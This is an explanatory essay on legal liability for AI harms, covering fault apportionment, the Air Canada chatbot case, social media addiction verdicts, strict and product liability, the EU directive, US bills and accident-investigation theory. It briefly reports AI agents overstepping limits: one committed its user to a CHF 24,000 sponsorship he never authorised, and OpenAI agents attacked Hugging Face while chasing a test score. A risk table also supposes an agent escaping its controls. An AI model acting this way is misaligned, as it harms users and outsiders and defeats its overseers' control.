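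One of Yao's cases, from The New York Times, shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that much. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman could have told the agent not to spend anything. The agent's deployer could have made it ask before promising money, and the model's developer could have trained it to stay within its task. Each could say that one of the others was in a better position to prevent the mistake.

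Courts already have a method for dividing fault, which juries use after car crashes. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 10% on a user who had lost $100,000, the user would recover $90,000. Yao thinks courts lack a principled basis for setting the percentages, and would have them read the log of the interaction to find the step where the agent exceeded what its user had authorised. That step is easy to identify in Heyneman's case, because he had asked for meetings and the agent promised money.

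A log is good evidence of when things went wrong, but it does not show how much each party should have done beforehand. The company may also be the only one that has the log. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, go further than Yao and argue that human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate, so the law should replace inquiries into causation with strict or no-fault schemes, which do not require proof of carelessness.

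Fault is difficult to divide among defendants, so lawsuits are likely to be slow and expensive. But that difficulty is a poor reason to excuse the defendants as a group. If the developer and the deployer were both careless and both contributed to the harm, only their shares of the fault are uncertain.

### Judging the people behind the system

Ayres and Balkin would make the division easier by giving each party duties that suit its role. Designers would have to take reasonable care in choosing training data, build filters for harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as new problems appear. They would also have to warn users of particular risks, though a warning would not excuse a careless design. A company that hosts a program would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use if a reasonable person would know it might cause harm. People who ask a chatbot about someone's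 crimes would have to check the answer before publishing it.

The proposal would also prevent anyone from lowering the standard by replacing a person with a machine. For example, a financial adviser who must put clients' interests first would owe them the same high level of care if a program gave the advice.

These are objective standards, meaning that a court compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done and does not ask what they were thinking. Some laws, however, require proof of a guilty state of mind. Ayres and Balkin explain that the best reason for such laws is to protect human freedom, since people who feared being sued for every honest mistake would say less. They argue that a program has no such freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

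Fear of a defamation suit might lead a developer to make its chatbot refuse to discuss any politician's conduct, and readers would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin answer that courts do not excuse someone who knowingly defames a public figure just because an audience wants to listen. This answer covers deliberate lies but not honest mistakes, which American courts protect for the sake of public debate. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonableness offers better protection, because a court can count the lost information as part of the burden of a precaution.

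### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence rules to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

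Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had also not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

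The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, the case shows unusually clearly that a company can be responsible for a chatbot's answer regardless of who or what wrote it. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers held the airline responsible without knowing whether a person had written the false answer or a trained model had generated it.

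### The Los Angeles verdict

A much larger case reached a verdict in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. She testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems.

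Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields platforms from liability for what users post. The case was therefore not mainly about how feeds rank posts. The claim that AI does only what it is programmed to do is close to the truth for autoplay, which starts the next video because somebody wrote code for that.

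Meta argued that Kaley's problems came from a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Kaley had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which in California means more than a remote or trivial one. She did not have to prove that it was the only cause, or even the main one. The coroner in Molly Russell's case used a similar idea to describe the role of online material in her death.

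The jury found both companies negligent in designing or operating their platforms. It also found that they knew the platforms were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and failed to warn adequately. According to the Daily Journal, jurors split 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on the damages and how to divide them. The award needed at least nine votes.

| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
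| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 70% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | 30% | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both | 100% | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

The sum was small for both companies, but the case was a test for many others. In June 2026 there were more than 3,300 similar suits in California's state courts and about 2,400 in federal court, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026). If each ended with the same award, the total would be about $34 billion.

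The 70–30 split is some evidence that juries can divide fault. But that division was easier than the one Heyneman's case would require, because Kaley used two separate products and each company controlled its own.

### What malice means

In California, a jury can award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, only if it finds clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. This is a higher standard of proof than negligence requires.

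In ordinary speech, malice means wanting to hurt someone, but California's statute also covers despicable conduct by someone who wilfully and consciously disregards other people's rights or safety. On the day of the verdict, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explained malice as "highly egregious conduct". Judge Carolyn Kuhl later upheld the punitive award because Meta's operation of Instagram had involved "willful and conscious disregard" for its young users' safety, as quoted in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release by lawyers on Kaley's side. The release also quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Google's YouTube put profits before minors' safety.

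Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that the evidence included internal documents showing that executives knew about and discussed the products' addictive effects on children. This evidence was about people, so nobody had to decide whether Instagram's software wanted anything.

The finding makes it harder to call Kaley's harm unintended. The word is still accurate in the narrow sense that the finding does not imply anyone at Meta wanted her to become ill. But "unintended" also suggests an accident that surprised the companies, and the jury decided that they knew of the danger and carried on. This kind of malice still falls short of the near-certainty that lets a court treat a harm as intended, because a company can consciously disregard a risk without being certain that anyone will get hurt.

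A defender of the causal reading could say that executives who make a product addictive on purpose have given a harmful instruction. That is right if the executives saw compulsive use as harmful in itself and aimed for it anyway. But if they wanted children to keep watching and knew this might harm their health, they instructed the software to hold attention, and the depression was a risk they accepted. The jury's finding of malice is consistent with both accounts, so it does not settle which is true.

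### Appeals and settlements

After the trial, Meta argued that Section 230 protected it because Kaley was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since an endless feed would not addict anyone if it had no content. Kuhl rejected it on 9 June and refused to order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she said Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content".

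*YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. The appeals were still pending in early December 2026. If the companies win on Section 230, the ruling will establish that a statute shields them, not that they took reasonable care.

In the federal cases, an appeals court said in August that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give Meta immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Later that month, Meta settled with 48 states, ending a trial in Oakland in its second week. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to change how its platforms work for young people. New Mexico did not join the deal because it had already won in court. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports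 that a jury there imposed a $375 million penalty in March, and that a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million in August.

Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial reached jury selection in late October. Two young women, aged 16 and 18, blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled with the second of them on 30 October. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, reached an agreement with both by 2 November, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless towards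 them.

Other claimants have had less success. In November a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the judges agreed with a lower court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance.

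## Liability without fault, for products and dangerous activities

A negligence claim fails if the defendant took reasonable care, however badly the claimant suffered. For some products and activities, courts and legislatures have imposed strict liability instead. The claimant still has to prove what caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless or intended it.

One reason for strict liability is that a careful company can still leave other people with a large risk. For example, a company can reasonably decline to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would cut the chance of a $100 million loss only from 2% to 1.2%. But the 2% chance still costs somebody $2 million on average. If the company expects a profit of $1.5 million, negligence law lets it go ahead while outsiders bear the loss. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $500,000, so it would have to cancel the project, find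 a cheaper safeguard or charge its customers more.

Strict liability can also seem fairer, since the company, not its victims, chose the risk. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues for moving the risk from society to the companies that hope to profit from AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, adds that victims can hardly prove a fault in a model's design or training when only the developer has the evidence.

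The law already has ways to trace harm from a thing back to a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) mentions product liability and the rules on owned animals. If no such rule applies, according to the paper, the harm counts as an "act of god" and nobody pays.

### Reservoirs, elephants and explosives

In 1860 the water in a new Lancashire reservoir broke through into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner, John Rylands, had left its construction to engineers and contractors and did not know about the shafts. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords still made him pay. It held that someone who brings something on to their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes is liable for that damage, even if they were careful, unless this is an ordinary use of the land.

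The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 resemble the water in that reservoir, because the company had gathered something dangerous for its own purposes and it got out. But English judges now limit the rule to damage to land and property, and require that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of damage. The rule hardly fits a break-in over the internet or a chatbot that its developer released on purpose.

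The rule for animals depends on the species. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable if its dangerous nature leads it to injure someone. Traditionally, the keeper of a dog or a cow was strictly liable only if they knew that that particular animal tended to attack. In an English case from 1957, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was tame, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a species are dangerous.

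The rule for animals suits AI better than the rule for reservoirs, because it deals with behaviour that nobody directs. Most chatbots are more like dogs than elephants, so liability would depend on a known tendency to cause harm. One harmful incident would also reveal more than one dog bite does, because every copy of a model has the same weights. But animal law makes the keeper pay, not the breeder. The keeper of an AI agent would usually be the business that uses it, although the developer knows more about how it behaves and can do more to change that.

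American courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide judges, defines these as activities that create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. In 1977 Washington's supreme court applied strict liability to aerial crop spraying after chemicals drifted on to an organic farm. A farmer whose insecticide drifted to her neighbour's beehives could lose a similar case however careful she had been.

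Judges apply the doctrine sparingly. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to use it against a company whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ordinary care would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

An ordinary chatbot would fail the second condition, because so many people use chatbots. Training the most powerful models might pass, since few companies do it. Experts disagree widely about how much risk remains after reasonable care. A legislature could settle the matter without waiting for them to agree. The Future of Life Institute proposes a law that would apply the rule for ultra-hazardous activities to developers of the most powerful systems, but only if those systems cause a catastrophe.

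### Employers and their employees

If a courier runs a red light while delivering parcels and injures someone, her employer has to pay for the injuries, however carefully it hired and trained her. This rule applies only if an employee committed a tort in the course of the job.

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees applies only when the employee has committed a tort, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. The rule looks like the best match for an AI agent, which also does tasks for somebody else's benefit, but an agent has no legal duties to breach and so cannot commit a tort. A court could pretend that the agent was a person and ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable. LawAI worries that this would hide important differences between people and machines, and would rather consider giving AI systems duties of their own.

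The court would also have to decide whether the agent was still doing its job. Employees are still doing their job when they do it badly, but not when they go off on business of their own. Sebastian Heyneman's agent, which promised 24,000 Swiss francs when he had asked for meetings in Davos, was probably doing its job badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify, because they were trying to score well on the test OpenAI had set them, but Hugging Face was not part of that test.

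### Product defects

William Greenman was using a home workshop tool, a Christmas present from his wife, when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. In 1963 California's supreme court held that he did not have to prove the manufacturer careless. It was enough that the tool had a defect that made it unsafe and that the defect had injured him. Most states soon adopted similar rules, which now distinguish three kinds of defect:

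- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked rung on one stepladder.
- A design defect affects every copy, as when all the stepladders have too narrow a base.
- A failure to warn means that the instructions leave out a danger users need to know about, such as the most weight the ladder can hold.

Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. A ladder maker pays for a cracked rung however good its inspections were. For design defects, many courts use a risk-utility test, which compares the risk with the cost of a safer alternative. Suppose a wider base would add $4 to each of 100,000 ladders and prevent ten falls that cost $60,000 each. The change would cost $400,000 and save $600,000, so the narrower design is defective. Learned Hand's test for negligence uses nearly the same calculation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?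 (Part II)* notes that the American Law Institute moved design defects to this test in 1998, which brought them closer to negligence than to strict liability.

Courts in some states still ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is easier for victims, who don't have to describe a better design, but it gives little guidance when consumers don't know what to expect from a new technology.

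Courts have also had to decide whether software is a product. One court let Megan Garcia's claim against Character.AI proceed, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites that ruling as a sign that judges are becoming more willing to treat software as a product.

### Whether a bad model is a bad design or a bad copy

Anyone can compare a stepladder's cracked rung with the design drawing, but a trained model has no drawing of that kind. The apple classifier, for example, learned to recognise the blue tray instead of the bruises. It matched its design in the sense that its code ran exactly as written and its training procedure worked, but the whole product departed from what the engineers intended, which was a bruise detector.

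The choice determines what the packer has to prove. If the tray is a manufacturing defect, she only has to show that the classifier does not detect bruises as intended. If it is a design defect, a court using the risk-utility test will ask her for a better design. She could answer that the engineers should have photographed each apple both on and off the tray, which would have cost little. Someone suing over a large language model would have a much harder time because they might have to show which change to billions of examples would have prevented one bad answer, and whether it would have made other answers worse.

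Chatbots create another difficulty because they choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers about a certain medicine. To the patient who receives it, that answer looks like a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked rung on one ladder in a good batch. I think it is more accurately a design defect, because the faulty answer came from the same weights as the others and every copy of the model has the same tendency. But the patient then gets less protection than someone injured by the one bottle in 10,000 that explodes.

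The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would avoid part of this problem. According to Bexis (2025), it would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and an unreasonably dangerous defect, but has no separate claim for a manufacturing defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill replaces "manufacturing" with wording about the process used to produce the system, and that a claimant could sometimes prove that a system was defective without identifying the defect. That would help the patient, who can show what the chatbot answered but not why it gave that answer.

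### Benavides v. Tesla

One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

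Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the system did too little to check that the driver was paying attention. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla answered that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car available at the time would have prevented the crash. Judge Beth Bloom rejected a manufacturing defect claim before the trial but let the jury consider the claims about the design and the warnings.

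In August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs on both:

| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McGee | 67% | $86.4 million | none |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |
| Total | 100% | $129 million | $200 million |

McGee was not a defendant at the trial, and Tesla does not have to pay his share, so the verdict against the company came to about $243 million. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn it or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, and an appeal would go to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

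Benavides is strong evidence against the causal reading, the claim that no AI harm occurs without a harmful instruction. Neither McGee nor anyone at Tesla wanted the crash, and a jury that heard both sides found that the car's design and warnings contributed to it. In contrast, most of the chatbot lawsuits have produced only allegations or settlements.

The case is less useful as a guide to trained models, because the plaintiffs mostly criticised choices that people had made, such as where drivers could turn Autopilot on, and did not have to find a fault in a neural network's weights. It is also a poor example of a careful company having to pay. The jury awarded punitive damages, which Florida allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so it evidently thought Tesla's conduct was much worse than an honest mistake.

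### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

The new directive defines software as a product, whether it is installed on a device or supplied over the internet, and its introductory notes mention AI systems. Information is not a product, so a wrong drug dose in an e-book gives the reader no claim under these rules. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot counts as information or as a malfunction of the software.

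Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product could foreseeably be used and whether it can keep learning after its release. The claimant does not have to choose between alleging a design defect and alleging a manufacturing defect.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume a defect if:

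- the company does not disclose that evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court will presume it. The directive's notes give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

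The patient whose message about chest pain went to the bottom of the clinic's inbox could use these rules against the software's supplier. He might get the supplier's test results, show that the software probably ranked urgent messages badly, and leave the supplier to prove otherwise. He would not need to find where, among the software's millions of weights, broken English was linked to slow replies. But he would still have to show that a quicker reply would have prevented the damage to his heart.

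A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It must prove this for the whole period in which the product was under its control, which may last years for a chatbot with regular updates. A company that left a sycophantic model running could not rely on this defence, because researchers had described sycophancy well before OpenAI's update of April 2025. The defence would apply if the model had learned a shortcut that no available test could have revealed. Member states may, within limits, exclude the defence.

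The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It would therefore have helped neither Heyneman nor Jake Moffatt, who bought full-price tickets because of Air Canada's chatbot. It also exempts free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove claims that depend on fault, including some that the product rules leave out. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law still governs these fault-based claims.

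### The American bills

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the surest route to safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", as quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But it is unclear whether current law makes them liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show who pays for damage by a rogue agent, or how careful its developer has to be. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in the same article that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, yet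 "no one could be liable under current law".

Several members of Congress want to change liability law for AI. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers liable for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the bill as a way to make suing easier for third parties. Unlike the customer who hires an agent, a stranger whose files it deletes has no chance to negotiate a contract with its supplier.

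The SAFE AI Act is broader. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November. It would let states adopt stronger protections and impose civil penalties, which go to the government and so do not compensate anyone, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The later discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. As of 4 December, neither the CLAIM Act nor the SAFE AI Act had become law.

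Other proposals keep a larger role for fault. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable if it had failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. Under the AI LEAD Act, a company that offers someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

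A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies and leave the companies to settle their shares among themselves. Victims would then be spared much of the work of dividing fault between a developer and its business customers.

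Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that new technology needs new statutes. He argues that general rules such as tort law have survived many inventions, and that large companies tend to capture laws written for a particular technology. Greenman's case supports him, because judges created that rule without a statute. The rule on employers fits his argument less well, because it cannot apply to an AI agent unless judges decide that an agent can commit a tort. They might, but victims could wait years for a ruling.

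### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

A negligence claimant usually has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Weil thinks this requirement asks too little of companies that build systems nobody knows how to make reliably safe. The most important precaution may not exist yet, and a court cannot blame a developer for failing to use it. If the developer had to pay for the harm anyway, it would have a reason to fund safety research or delay a release. Weil sees another advantage, summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, in that liability grows with the danger a company creates, without a regulator having to predict that danger.

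This works only for harm that a company can afford. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans to release a system with these risks:

| Possible event | Chance | Loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent escapes its controls and does limited damage | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Agent escapes its controls and causes a catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The catastrophe accounts for nearly all of the average loss. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so the risk costs its owners only 0.01% of $50 billion, or $5 million. They would refuse to pay $20 million for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth $100 million to everyone else.

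Weil's most unusual proposal is to charge for the catastrophe when the smaller accident happens. A court would add punitive damages according to the risk that the accident revealed:

punitive damages = average loss from the catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Here that is $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion. With the $10 million in compensation, the company faces a 5% chance of paying $2.01 billion, or $100.5 million on average. Since that equals the average loss from both events and the company could afford the award, it would now have a financial reason to buy the $20 million safeguard.

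American courts could not easily do this today. They normally award punitive damages for malice or something close to it, whereas Weil would impose them on a company that had behaved no worse than its competitors. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 200 times. The sum also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which no expert could prove right. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would cut the award to $200 million.

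Even without the punitive damages, strict liability is an expensive way to compensate people. Economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that for every dollar a victim of a defective product receives, about another dollar goes to legal costs. Health or accident insurance can pay the same victim without a dispute over whether the product was defective. New Zealand has gone furthest in this direction, with a public scheme that covers accidental injuries regardless of fault, and injured people there generally cannot sue for compensation.

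This is a good objection to using lawsuits as insurance, but Weil's main purpose is to prevent harm, and a victim's health insurance does not make an AI developer more careful. Polinsky and Shavell think customers and regulators already push makers of widely sold products towards safety. That is plausible when customers can stop buying the product, but much less so for Hugging Face, which was not a customer in OpenAI's test. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where an AI system harms outsiders. The approaches can also work together, and ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on how to combine them.

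Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, object to strict liability because they cannot recall a model, watch how people use it or refuse service to a dangerous user, and they may earn nothing from it. A university laboratory could go bankrupt because a stranger removed its model's safeguards. Exempting developers from liability once their model has been substantially altered, as the Future of Life Institute's product bill does, would protect the laboratory. It might also protect a company that published a dangerous model knowing that its safeguards would be easy to remove.

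Being unable to pay for harm is not normally a good excuse for causing it. A builder's inability to pay for broken windows would be no reason to let him use dynamite in a city street. But an open model may bring researchers and small businesses large benefits that its developer cannot charge for. If the developer has to pay for all the harm and collects hardly any of the benefit, it may withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. Limiting strict liability to the most powerful systems would reduce this problem, because most open-weight developers would then face only the ordinary rules.

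The objection about catastrophe is the most serious, and Weil's formula resolves only part of it, because it works only if there are small accidents that resemble the large one and are much more common. If a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe, no earlier award will have made the company more careful, and there may be nobody left who can pay or collect. Compulsory insurance would help with losses of a few billion dollars, and insurers might require safety tests before selling a policy, but insurers can go bankrupt too. Congress required nuclear power operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common pool, but it also capped the total they could owe.

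Compensation cannot undo mass deaths, so for risks of that size, somebody needs the power to block a release. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary that power and also make developers liable.

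## How accident investigators explain harm that no one intended

Accident investigators work on preventing future accidents, whereas a court can decide who must pay for an accident without finding out how to prevent another. Investigators don't need to find anyone who gave a bad order, so their methods suit harm that nobody intended.

### Why air crash inquiries do not assign blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air crashes in Annex 13 to the treaty on international flying. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) restates the main rule, which is that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Governments can still prosecute or fine people, but only in separate proceedings.

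The rule exists partly because blame can end an inquiry too soon. During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept retracting their wheels after landing when they meant to retract the wing flaps. Calling this "pilot error" was accurate, but it would not have helped the next pilot. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat side by side and felt the same. Attaching a small wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control largely solved the problem.

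Investigators also need people to admit their mistakes. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars anyone from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), part of the board's rules, says Congress wanted to keep the board out of such suits and stop it from having too much influence on them. The ban covers the board's conclusions, but lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports and question the investigators about what they saw, though not about their opinions.

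Investigators should not answer to the company involved, even if they avoid assigning blame. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article on air law, stresses that Annex 13 combines the no-blame rule with requirements for independence.

### Reason, Perrow and Leveson

James Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a nurse, and it usually has an immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing or management that goes unnoticed until it contributes to an accident. The clinic that stopped having a nurse skim patients' messages created a latent condition.

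Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, so that together they miss one in 1,000. If a manager removes one, the other two miss ten in 1,000. If bad management weakens all three, so that each misses three in ten, together they miss 27 in 1,000. A management decision can therefore do more damage than an operator's mistake.

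The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that two features together make disasters inevitable in some systems. The first is complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common. He thought extra safety devices could make things worse by adding interactions, and he wanted society to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

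Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. She starts with the constraints a system must obey, such as "the engines must not stop before the spacecraft lands", and asks who or what enforces each one. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the thing it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, which is possible even if nothing breaks.

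One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999. Investigators thought the software had probably registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The software met its written requirements, but nobody had included a requirement to ignore the jolt.

Leveson and Perrow disagree about whether such disasters are avoidable. She sees complexity as a reason to design better controls, whereas he thought some systems would have disasters however well they were designed. His view conflicts with Reason's advice to build several layers of defence. Leveson criticises Reason's Swiss cheese picture for suggesting that accidents are chains of separate failures, when one budget cut can weaken every safeguard at once. Her criticism applies more to the picture than to Reason, who thought management decisions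 could have this effect.

Hindsight is a problem for all three theories. Almost every organisation has weaknesses, and an investigator who already knows the outcome can always find some. In 1999 Reason himself asked whether investigators were casting the net too widely. An explanation is more convincing if someone can show that changing the supposed cause would have prevented the accident.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

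On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video.

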